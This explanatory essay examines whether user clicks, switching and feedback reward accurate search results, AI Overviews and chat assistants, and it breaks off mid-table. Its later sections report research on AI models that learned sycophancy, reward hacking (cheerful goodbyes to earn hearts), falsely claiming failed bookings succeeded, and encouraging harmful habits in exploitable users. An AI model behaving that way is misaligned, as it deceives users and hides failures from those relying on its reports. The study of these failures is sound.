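Some users switch away from a default search engine. When the Firefox browser made Yahoo its default in 2014, most users went back to Google, according to evidence that Google cited at trial. On Windows computers, where Microsoft's Edge browser comes with Bing, Google handled about 80% of searches. Most of these were made in Chrome, which people had downloaded, but Google's share was already about 80% when Chrome first appeared. Among people who stayed with Edge, however, Bing handled about 80% of searches.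 The court credited an expert's testimony that defaults are weaker when the product is poor or unfamiliar. People may therefore tolerate a slightly worse engine but leave one that is obviously worse.

### Paying people to try Bing

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment meant to separate habit from preference among people in the United States who searched on desktop or laptop computers. The researchers recruited participants online in March and April 2024 and used a browser extension to record their searches until two months after the first survey. The final analysis included 1,461 people, about 96% of whom normally used Google.

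The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to groups. One group had to choose a default engine and received instructions for setting it. Another could earn $10 by making Bing the default for two days, after which nobody reminded them to switch back. The researchers offered each member of the largest group $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, after which they would choose between the engines again. A control group received no help or payment to switch.

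| What Google users were offered | How many moved to Bing | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| A choice of default, with no payment | 1.2% | Bing's share stayed very low |
| $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then a choice | 58% | 33% of those who moved chose to keep Bing |
| $10 to make Bing the default for two days | 81% accepted | Bing still had a 46% share among those who moved after two months |

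Hardly anyone left Google when the researchers only removed the effort of switching. This fits the court's 2025 remedies ruling, which found that screens asking people to choose an engine had not been shown to increase competition. It also suggests that most people were not stuck with an engine they disliked.

Google users were partly mistaken about Bing, though. Before the experiment, 61% of them said Google was a lot better. After two weeks with Bing, people rated it considerably higher relative to Google, but on average they still preferred Google. In a final survey, 66% of the respondents who had kept Bing said they did so because it was better than they had expected, and 57% because they had got used to it (they could give more than one reason). The second reason makes the result harder to interpret, because people can get used to a product without discovering that it is good.

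Others stayed on Bing through inattention. Among the people surveyed who had changed their default for two days and still used Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep it. Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of users never reconsider their default. If so, about a third of an engine's users would put no pressure on it to improve.

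#### Reversing the results

For some of the people who accepted $10 to use Bing, the browser extension reversed the order of the ordinary links on each results page without their knowledge. Allcott and colleagues could then check whether people who saw these worse results were less likely to keep Bing.

Participants who saw Bing's results in reversed order rated its relevance and overall quality lower than people who saw the normal order, and the share of searches in which they clicked on the top link fell from about 24% to 8%. But when they chose an engine after two weeks, the reversal had reduced Bing's share by only 3.4 percentage points. The margin of error included both no effect and a loss of up to 9 points.

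The reversal also roughly doubled the rate at which people clicked on advertisements, from 1.7% to 3.6%. This supports the suspicion that revenue in Google's 2020 test understated the harm to users. A search engine that sells advertisements could even earn more in the short term by making its other results less useful.

This is the clearest evidence in the study against relying on users to leave engines that give worse results. People who could see that the results were worse mostly made the same choice as everyone else when asked to choose. They had used the worse version for only two weeks, and a bigger sample might have detected a modest effect. But a badly ordered list is much easier to notice than a false answer, because users can spot irrelevant captions without medical knowledge.

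### The case that quality won

Google's lawyer had a good reply at trial to the claim that the company's position came from contracts and habit, arguing that better search engines had repeatedly displaced larger ones. Lycos overtook WebCrawler, AltaVista overtook Lycos, and Google overtook AltaVista, each time starting with fewer queries to learn from. The court's transcript shows that Oard, the government's expert, agreed that Google had introduced valuable improvements but would not say that they had caused its rise.

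The improvements help show what users may have rewarded. Google's best-known advance was PageRank, which uses links between pages to help order results. Google also used the words in links to find pages it had not yet visited, and it returned only pages that matched all the words in a query, while AltaVista accepted pages that matched any of them. PageRank may have helped reliable sites, since people often link to sources they trust. The other two changes mainly made results more complete and relevant.

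Allcott and colleagues also used their experimental results to model a market in which everyone paid attention, knew how good both engines were and could switch without effort. They estimated that Bing's share of US desktop searches would rise from 11% to 24%, leaving Google with 76%, so most people would apparently still prefer Google. But the participants were younger and more educated than American adults in general, and the model assumes that two weeks is long enough to learn how good an engine is.

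On desktop computers, though, Google's lead in quality may have been smaller than its lead in users. The court found that Bing's quality there was comparable to Google's, and cited one document in which Bing did better on overall preference. The government's side argued that more users supply more data, which improves the results and attracts more users. Whether this helps accuracy depends on which aspects of the results the data improves.

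#### What more data improves

Allcott and colleagues measured this with Bing's logs. They selected 43,991 queries that had not appeared on Bing in the previous year and followed them for another year. They measured quality by how often users clicked on the top result. To avoid mistaking changes in the users for improvements in the engine, they counted only changes in clicking that they could attribute to Bing placing a different page first.

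Each doubling of the number of searches for a query added roughly half a percentage point to the click rate, so the first thousand searches helped much more than the next thousand. Allcott and colleagues estimated that if Bing had Google's data, the click rate on its top result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, although they called this part of their analysis more speculative than the experiment.

Earlier studies found gains of a similar size. According to Allcott and colleagues, a 2017 study by He and co-authors reported that the click rate rose by about 2 percentage points as the number of searches for a query went from 300 to 1,900. Schaefer and Sapi reported in 2023 that it rose by 3 to 5 points between the first search and the 5,000th. These studies support the view that user data improves search, if improvement means a higher click rate.

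In the earlier asthma example, swapping the correct page with the false blog also produced more clicks. A search engine could therefore improve by this measure while its top answer became wrong.

Raters' scores are a somewhat better test because Google tells raters to penalise false information. The scores barely changed in Fox's retraining experiment, but the court gave this result little weight, partly because Google had already used its larger supply of data to design the systems. Oard also testified that the same experiment showed substantial differences on rare queries. But neither expert separated the effect on accuracy from the effect on everything else raters score.

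The size of the data advantage may matter less than whether users notice its effects. Allcott and colleagues predicted that giving Bing all of Google's click data would leave the two companies' market shares almost unchanged, partly because most Google users would never learn that Bing had improved. Likewise, a rival that became more accurate might serve its existing users better, but the people it needed to attract would still judge it by its old reputation.

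### Leaving because an answer was false

None of these studies measured whether people switched engines in response to false answers. Hu and colleagues studied satisfaction, Google lowered a score that mixes relevance with reliability, and Allcott and colleagues reversed the order of links without checking what the pages claimed. To test this directly, a company could give some users more false answers, keep the results equally relevant and attractive, and count how many people left over several months. Google's 2020 experiment shows that a test of that length is possible, but deliberately giving people false medical answers would be hard to justify. It would be safer to improve the answers for one group and compare how often each group came back.

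A rough calculation suggests why the effect might be small. Gomes estimated that offensive or clearly misleading results affected about 0.25% of daily queries, and the participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment made about 11 searches a day. If such results were spread evenly, each participant would see one about every 36 days. If they later discovered one in ten of these errors, they would catch their search engine in a clear error about once a year, or once every two years if it made half as many. Few people could detect that difference from experience. Subtler errors are more common, especially on medical questions, but users are also less likely to discover them.

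People would also need to know whether another engine would have done better. In the experiment, only 6.6% of users used an engine other than their default for more than a tenth of their searches. The court found no evidence that people tend to compare search engines before choosing one. Someone who discovers a false answer on Google may reasonably blame the website that published it, or assume that Bing would have shown the same page.

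Some users might leave a search engine because its results are accurate. A person who believes vaccines cause autism may be annoyed by an engine that puts health agencies first and prefer one that returns pages they agree with. In White and Horvitz's study, people spent less time on pages that contradicted their beliefs, and they might also use a search engine less if its results contradicted them. A company that saw only the departures could not tell these users from people who had left because its answers were wrong.

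## AI answers on the search results page

People who find a false claim on a website can blame the website, even if Google sent them there. They have less reason to blame a website for a false AI Overview, because Google's own software wrote the answer. Bonk (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* that a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews in June 2026.

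Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. AI Mode, which followed in 2025, replaces the ranked list with a chat where users can ask follow-up questions.

### How Google assembles an answer

Both products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds pages and a language model uses them to write an answer. When someone asks whether yoga helps asthma, Google first decides whether to show an overview. If it does, it retrieves pages on the subject and gives them to its language model, Gemini, which writes a short answer with links to some of them. Gemini also learned from its training text, so it can write things that appear on none of the pages.

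Clicks still influence this process. The 2025 remedies ruling in the antitrust case describes FastSearch, a system that finds pages for Gemini models quickly, though the results are of somewhat lower quality. It relies on signals from RankEmbed, which Google trained partly on search logs. Clicks on the asthma blog could therefore help similar pages reach the model.

But *Does the Citation Matter?* found that overviews on health questions cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results. They cited commercial publishers such as WebMD more often than the ranked results did, and government and academic health sites less often. The cited pages also scored slightly lower on four of six credibility measures, including whether a page disclosed its funding. Google had spent years adjusting its ranking to favour authoritative medical sites, and the overviews seem to have benefited only partly from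 that work.

### Fewer clicks

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examined the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. The adults made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary.

| What users did next | No AI summary | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an ordinary result | 15% | 8% |
| Clicked on a link in the summary | – | 1% |
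| Ended their browsing session | 16% | 26% |

Searches with an AI summary tended to be longer than those without one. Google showed a summary for 53% of queries with ten or more words, but for only 8% of those with one or two. People may click less on long queries for reasons unrelated to the summaries. Pew Research Center also had to rerun the March searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some users may have seen a different page. Google complained of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a paper that gives the same click rates, acknowledges that observational data can't show whether the summaries caused the difference.

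*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) provides much better evidence, from an experiment. The researchers recruited 1,065 people in the United States to use a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For one group, the extension removed every overview and moved the links up to fill the gap. A control group saw Google as usual. More than 95% of the people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

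PPC Land reports the figures from the June revision of the paper. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked on outside websites 0.37 times per search, compared with 0.62 times for people whose overviews were hidden. People clicked on no outside websites in 73% of these searches when overviews were shown and 54% when they were hidden. The two groups behaved alike on searches that didn't trigger an overview, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page.

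### What silence means

These figures imply that showing overviews on 1,000 searches that trigger them leads to about 250 fewer clicks and about 190 more searches that end without a click. Some of those 190 are good abandonment, but they look the same in the log as searches in which someone believed a false answer.

Google also can't learn which overview users prefer, as it can with ranked links, because it shows them only one. Users who open an overview's sources are best placed to notice that it is false, but in Pew Research Center's data, users opened them on 1% of visits.

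The remaining clicks have become harder to interpret. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) at Renmin University of China and the search company Baidu point out that a visit of more than 30 seconds can now be a bad sign. They give two reasons why someone might read an overview and then spend a long time on a page below it: the overview left out what they wanted to know, or it made them curious about something else. A third possibility, which matters more for accuracy, is that the person doubts the overview and is checking it.

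Wang and colleagues tried to tell such cases apart with a language model. They gave it the query, the overview and the text of any page the user viewed or clicked on. The model classifies each action as a sign of satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither, then predicts a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers trained and tested it on ratings from users, including 6,589 collected through a pop-up question under the overviews of an unnamed search engine. It predicted these ratings better than existing methods. But like earlier models of satisfaction, it would count a false overview as a success if users believed the overview.

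### Google's claims about satisfaction

In August 2025, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, published *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) in response to complaints about lost traffic. She wrote that people were "happier with the experience" and were searching more than ever. She said total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks" than before. A quality click is one after which the user doesn't quickly go back to the results, so it has the same weakness as a satisfied click.

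The post contained almost no data. Reid mentioned "billions of clicks" but gave no satisfaction score and didn't say how Google had measured happiness or how much clicks had changed. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* noted that Google also didn't say how many queries led to a click. In December 2026, Google began showing website owners how many clicks they get from AI Overviews and AI Mode (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*). These figures will help outsiders check the claims about traffic, but not about happiness.

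The average quality of clicks could rise without anyone finding better pages. In a later interview, Reid said that AI mostly cuts "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, takes a quick fact and leaves (Search Engine Land, *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*). If overviews replaced only these short visits, the remaining visits would be longer on average, even if users behaved the same on every other page.

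Agarwal and Sen found no sign of even this effect. People who saw overviews and people who didn't were about equally likely to press the back button or leave a page within ten seconds, and they spent similar amounts of time on the pages they opened. Reid's statement about total traffic could still be true, because it covered all of Google's users over a year. Google could send fewer clicks per search and still send as many overall if people searched more.

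AI overviews didn't noticeably make people search more in the experiment. The control group, which saw overviews, averaged 98 searches in two weeks, and the group without them averaged about five fewer. The margin of error runs from about 22 fewer to 12 more, so a moderate effect is possible. The result for satisfaction is clearer, because both groups rated Google search about 4 out of 5 and gave it nearly identical ratings for information quality and ease of finding things.

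If people are equally satisfied when every overview disappears, their satisfaction probably also wouldn't change if the overviews became somewhat more or less accurate. A company that watched only satisfaction scores would have trouble telling a more accurate version from a less accurate one.

Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode for every search. Many of these participants dropped out or found ways to avoid it. Those who stayed rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower than the control group did, and the quality of the information 1.15 points lower. They had to use AI Mode even to find a particular website, so people who choose to use it may like it much more. The researchers also didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so the lower ratings don't show that AI Mode was less accurate.

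### How often overviews are right

*The New York Times* commissioned the AI company Oumi to test AI Overviews with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. Oumi tested 4,326 searches in two rounds, one in October 2025 and one in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Search Engine Land reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between the rounds. The share of correct answers whose linked pages didn't fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder. The last two rows below combine these figures.

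| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 91% |
| Correct, but not fully supported by the links | 31% | 51% |
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |

The overviews became more accurate but harder to check. In February, nine in ten were right, but the pages they linked to fully supported only two in five.

Google said the study had "serious holes", The Decoder reports. One likely weakness is that Oumi's software for checking sources is too strict. *Does the Citation Matter?* used the same software and compared its results with human judgement on 100 statements. The two disagreed on 19, and in 16 of those the people found support the software had missed.

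Oumi also calculated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, according to the newspaper's article, as quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?* Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. If every search had an overview, a 9% error rate would produce about 51 million wrong answers an hour. At the 41% overview rate in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the figure would be about 21 million. The true number also depends on whether ordinary searches are harder or easier than SimpleQA's questions.

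#### Health questions

Many medical questions don't have a one-line answer, so testers have defined errors in other ways. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) submitted 1,508 queries about pregnancy and baby care. Human judges found 97% of the overviews relevant. When Google showed both an overview and a featured snippet, the two were inconsistent 33% of the time. Only 11% of the overviews included a medical safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor.

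The audit also tested whether the tone of a query affected the answer, for example if someone asked whether a food was "unsafe" instead of "safe" in pregnancy. It found no evidence that overviews took on the tone of the question. That is encouraging, because the wording of health queries strongly affected ranked results in earlier studies.

*Does the Citation Matter?* reports the most detailed accuracy test. In September 2026, it submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. For each question, physicians had listed what a good answer should say and, often, what it should avoid. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against these lists. On a sample of other answers, its grades had agreed with physicians' grades slightly better than the physicians' grades agreed with one another.

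| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of available points for accuracy | 54.2% |
| Share of available points for completeness | 21.6% |
| Overviews that passed a general check for factual errors | 93.4% |
| Overviews that made a specific error the physicians had listed | 22.2% |
| Overviews that referred emergencies with appropriate urgency | 94.9% |

Each row covers only the questions to which it applies. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, so the first figure doesn't mean that almost half of what the overviews said was false. The 22.2% is more worrying. It covers 2,065 questions for which physicians had named a false or potentially harmful claim, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Among overviews that passed the general check, 28% still made one of these errors. These questions were longer than most searches,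 and they may be unusually difficult because physicians had foreseen a way to get them wrong.

After correcting for their software's strictness, the researchers estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, but none of its cited pages gave that advice. Xu and colleagues had earlier found only 11% of claims unsupported, but their questions were simpler and not medical.

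Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete than the rest, and those without citations scored about the same as those with them. A user therefore can't judge an overview by how well its links seem to support it. Gemini may have written the answers mostly from its training and found pages to cite afterwards, though the study couldn't test this. High-risk questions were the most likely to get an overview with no links, at 17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones.

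Neither health study graded the accuracy of the ordinary search results for the same questions, so neither shows whether people would have learned more from those results.

### Who found the errors

Soon after the launch in 2024, Google's AI Overviews included advice to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. After users posted screenshots, Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, replied that before the launch the company had tried to make the feature fail, evaluated it on typical queries and tested it on some live traffic. She also said that users were more satisfied with their results and that the feature was about as accurate as featured snippets, but she didn't give an accuracy rate.

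The rocks answer came from a satirical article. Reid said that before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, and that there was little serious material on the subject. The question fell into a data void, like the "engineered famine" searches. Google then limited its use of satire and forum posts and restricted when overviews appear. It has since added overviews to its manual for quality raters.

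The errors that the *Guardian* reported in January 2026 were harder to spot than a suggestion to put glue on pizza. Some concerned liver blood tests, and could have led people with serious liver disease to think they were healthy. Google had called its overviews "helpful" and "reliable", but Patient Safety Learning noted that the company removed some of the health summaries after the investigation. Sify names "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" as one of the affected searches. The *Guardian* found that slightly different wording could still produce a summary.

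A person with liver disease who read a reassuring range in an AI answer would have had no reason to click, complain or search again. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI advice causes harm, no record exists outside the platform, users have nowhere to report it, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences.

Google says its AI Overviews tell people when it's important to get expert advice or verify an answer. Gregory reported in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the company was playing down these warnings.

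People outside Google brought all of these faults to public attention. Google's raters and engineers may have caught many others first, but the company would have had little reason to announce errors that nobody outside had seen. Users exposed the 2024 errors by mocking them on social media, not through their clicks.

### Growth in use and accuracy

Overviews had more than 2 billion monthly users by mid-2025, according to Hu and colleagues, and *Does the Citation Matter?* reports 2.5 billion in 2026. Their accuracy on SimpleQA also rose between October 2025 and February 2026. These figures don't establish that people came because the answers were getting better, or that their use made the answers better.

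Neither follows, because Google shows overviews by default and decides which searches get them. Overviews appeared on 18% of the searches in Pew Research Center's study in early 2025 and on about 41% of those in Agarwal and Sen's study a year later. The two studies sampled different people, but at least part of the growth probably reflects Google's decision to show overviews more often. The rise in accuracy coincided with the switch from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, and the test can't show whether user feedback contributed to the rise. The September 2026 test measured accuracy on health questions only once, so there is no trend in accuracy to compare with the growth in users.

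## Training AI assistants on user feedback

Like an AI Overview, an assistant such as ChatGPT gives one answer at a time, but its users can reply. They may complain that code it wrote doesn't run, ask again in different words or say thank you. The company can use these reactions to choose between versions of a model, as search companies do with rankings, or to change how the model writes.

### What assistants record

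Most of the usage signals have a close counterpart in search.

| Signal from an assistant | Nearest counterpart in search |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up, thumbs down or an emoji | The like and dislike buttons in the vaccination experiment |
| Asking for another answer to the same request | Returning to the results page and trying another link |
| Rephrasing the request | Rewording the query |
| Correcting the answer in words | Reporting a bad featured snippet |
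| Copying the answer | A satisfied click |
| Length of the conversation | Number of queries and time spent on a search |
| Coming back days later | Returning to the same search engine |
| Live experiment with two models | Live experiment with two rankings |

The user signals available to AI assistants share many of the weaknesses of those used by search engines. Someone who copies a false answer into an email probably believed it, so copying is not evidence that an answer is accurate. A long conversation can mean that the user is fascinated or stuck.

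User feedback on AI assistants improves on feedback from search mainly because users can write corrections, which can identify what was wrong. These corrections are also common. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users tried again and gave some feedback in 26.5% of their messages, and repeated the request without feedback in another 4.8%. Only 1.3% of messages were praise.

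People use the feedback buttons much less. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's assistant put a heart emoji, called a Love reaction, on about 0.1% of its messages. When the share of messages a new user gave a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-down ratings was associated with 7% lower odds. As with return visits to search engines, this doesn't establish that better answers brought people back, since someone who enjoys chatting with an assistant may both send hearts and return.

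### From a reaction to a reward

A developer first trains a language model on a lot of text, then on examples of good responses, and finally with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last stage. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score, or reward, combines several signals, such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

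Nobody has rated the responses that a model writes during training, so the developer needs to predict what users would think of them. Meta collected a million of its assistant's responses, a tenth of which had received a heart, and trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses would get one. For each training prompt, the assistant wrote four responses and learned from the one that scored best. Meta also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, trained on paid annotators' judgements. This resembles Google's plan to predict which results would get clicks, boost them and fix the problems.

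The weights on the rewards largely determine what the model learns. Suppose an assistant can answer the question about yoga and asthma in three ways. The scores below are invented, and each total is a weighted average of the scores for correctness and liking.

| | Careful answer | Cheerful exaggeration | False cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Predicted liking | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
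| Total with 20% weight on liking | **0.82** | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Total with 40% weight on liking | 0.74 | **0.76** | 0.44 |
| Total with 90% weight on liking | 0.54 | 0.84 | **0.87** |

Giving moderate weight to how much users like an answer is enough to replace the careful answer with one that exaggerates the benefits. A promise of a cure would require a much larger weight, so a developer who tested only for blatant falsehoods could miss the exaggeration.

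### Writing an answer to win the signal

A search engine can only rank pages that other people have written. If every page said that yoga doesn't cure asthma, clicks couldn't move a page claiming that it does to the top of the results. A language model can write a sentence that nobody has published, and if that sentence receives a high reward, training makes similar sentences more likely.

Website owners also adapted their writing to search engines, as the content farms did, but they were separate businesses, and Google could rank their sites lower. When a developer trains a model on feedback, it changes its own software, and the training can affect answers to questions on which no user has given feedback. Controlling the model can also help accuracy, because an AI developer can train it not to write a false sentence, while a search company can't correct one on someone else's page.

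Meta's results show that a model can get more positive feedback without becoming more helpful. In a live experiment, Han and colleagues compared a baseline with two models trained to earn hearts, one with a weight of 0.1 on this reward and the other with a weight of 0.3. Users gave hearts 9.7% more often to the first model and 28% more often to the second. Hearts were rare, so the larger increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Helpfulness scores fell by about 4% for the first model and 16% for the second.

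The models had become more cheerful and said goodbye more often. Users often sent a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.8% in the most heavily trained model, which sometimes said goodbye in reply to an unclear message. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted.

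People often sent hearts for factual answers that they thought were correct, yet Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. Meta had to check factuality separately. Hearts were most common in emotional conversations, so thumbs ratings or written corrections might contain more information about truth.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers were too focused on pleasing people. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

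The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data and better use of memory. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the example above, this would be like giving correctness less weight and liking more.

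Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations showed nothing alarming, and the small number of users who tried the model in a live experiment seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch process included no test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model.

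OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring how people used the update and what they said about it, and by Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Users' comments helped OpenAI identify the problem, although users' ratings had probably contributed to it.

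OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It had mostly used tests of deception and hallucination (false statements presented as fact) to track progress. It now promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release. Good results from a live experiment would no longer be enough to override these concerns. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models early and publish each update's known limitations.

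OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This might catch flattery that people grow tired of, but it would be less likely to catch a false medical answer if people never discover the error, because they could remain satisfied with the answer for years.

The episode is good evidence that a live experiment can favour a model that its developer later judges to be worse. Google's engineers had seen something similar when small improvements in page quality did badly in their experiments. The OpenAI episode is weaker evidence against thumbs ratings in particular, because OpenAI had made several changes at once and didn't report what happened without the new reward. OpenAI also gave no accuracy figures for the two versions, although a model that validates mistaken beliefs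 will presumably produce more false statements.

### Answers that users cannot check

Several months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the effect of user feedback alone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained small language models to earn approval from users simulated by other models. In one scenario, the assistant tried to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when told about it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to keep asking for details as though nothing had failed, or to talk the user out of the trip.

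In another scenario, users described harmful habits to a chatbot that acted as a therapist. Even when only 2% of users would reward it for encouraging these habits, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from details about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity changed little or not at all, and a company tracking average satisfaction would have seen an improvement.

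The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training had limited effect, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to discard harmful conversations worked better, and it stopped the booking assistant from claiming false successes. But the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder to detect. The models were old and small, and the researchers chose scenarios where they expected trouble. The study therefore shows what training on bad feedback can produce, but not how often real users give such feedback.

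The booking assistant could benefit from lying because its user couldn't see the outcome. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied simulated users who could see the outcome and others who couldn't. Small models attempted tasks by day, and each night Kongsilp trained them on the attempts that a judge had accepted. One kind of judge was a separate model that read the users' reactions but never saw whether the task had succeeded.

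In a simulated online shop, users knew whether they had received the right product. Four of five models trained with the best version of a judge that interpreted users' reactions did nearly as well for two weeks as models that learned from the true outcomes. They later fell behind, and by day 60 they did no better than models that judged their own work. In a customer-service simulation, users saw only the conversation, not the company's database. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the assistant had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway.

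Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, models tended to finish worse when more of their lessons came from failed attempts (a correlation of −0.81). The shop and the customer-service simulation differed in other ways, so visibility may not fully explain their different results. But Kongsilp's explanation is plausible, since a user's reaction can't reflect information the user didn't have. Someone who thanks an assistant for a false answer about asthma probably can't see the error, much like the customers in the simulation.

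### Preferences for answers with sources

Links to sources should make an answer easier to check, and an assistant that learns to provide them might become more trustworthy. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined whether people reward good sources. They built a public website where users asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models with web access, and could vote for the answer they preferred. They collected 12,652 votes over seven weeks.

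The researchers used a statistical model to predict the winner of each pair from the two systems' overall strength and differences between their answers, such as length. A positive coefficient for a feature means that answers with more of it tended to win.

| Feature of the answer | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.33 |
| Number of citations | 0.21 |
| Claims whose citation supported them | 0.29 |
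| Claims whose citation was irrelevant | 0.27 |

The last two rows come from about 800 conversations in which a language model compared each claim with the page it cited. Irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning the user's vote as supporting citations were. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with winning, so users didn't clearly penalise them. Training on these votes could teach a model to add links whether or not they supported the text, and its answers would seem better to anyone who didn't open the links.

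These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in ways that the researchers didn't measure. Users also seem to want different things from different questions, since an answer's length mattered only about half as much when they wanted to look up a fact. Answers that cited Wikipedia tended to lose, just as captions containing "wikipedia" had lost clicks in the Windows Live logs. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles can be too broad, or too old for questions about recent events, so users may have had good reasons to prefer other sources.

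One comparison is more favourable to users. Researchers offered people two versions of the same Gemini model, one with web search and one without, and hid the citations. On requests for facts, users preferred the version with search. They couldn't have been reacting to the links, so they may have noticed better information. However, the researchers didn't check which answers were true. They suggest that users liked the web-based answers for their names, dates and precise figures, which false answers can also contain.

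### Training on real conversations

Since 2025, several groups have trained models on what users write during ordinary conversations. Liu, Zhang and Choi's *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reported mixed results from training models to favour answers that users praised and avoid those they criticised. Some users had praised answers to harmful requests that the model should have refused. The researchers also used the content of complaints to write better answers for training. Models trained on these answers often improved on short, simple questions, but on harder ones they did worse than models trained on answers written without the complaints. Another AI model scored all the trained models' answers for general quality, so the results provide little evidence about factual accuracy.

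Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from a user's reply without first classifying it as praise or criticism. They take each word (or part of a word) in the model's original answer and calculate how likely the model was to write it. They then show the model the user's reply and calculate the probability again:

*learning signal = log (probability after seeing the reply ÷ probability before seeing it)*

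Suppose the model had a 60% chance of writing "cures" in its answer about asthma. The user replies that a doctor said otherwise, and the chance falls to 15%. The signal is log(0.15 ÷ 0.60), or about −1.4, so training makes the word less likely next time. If the reply is unrelated, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing. Because the method depends on how the model interprets the reply, a false correction might have little effect on a model with accurate knowledge of the subject, but a model that tends to agree with users would learn the user's mistake.

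Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations, which generally made the models better at following instructions. Their scores barely changed on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. It is reassuring that learning from users didn't make the models noticeably worse on questions with known answers, but it didn't make them much better either.

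Other studies found larger gains with simulated feedback. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 incorrect maths solutions and had simulated users point out the errors. Training on the corrected solutions improved results in science as well as maths. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), an AI model wrote comments on maths answers, some in the casual style of users and some in the style of professional reviewers. Training on the casual comments worked nearly as well.

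| Training feedback | Test with known answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
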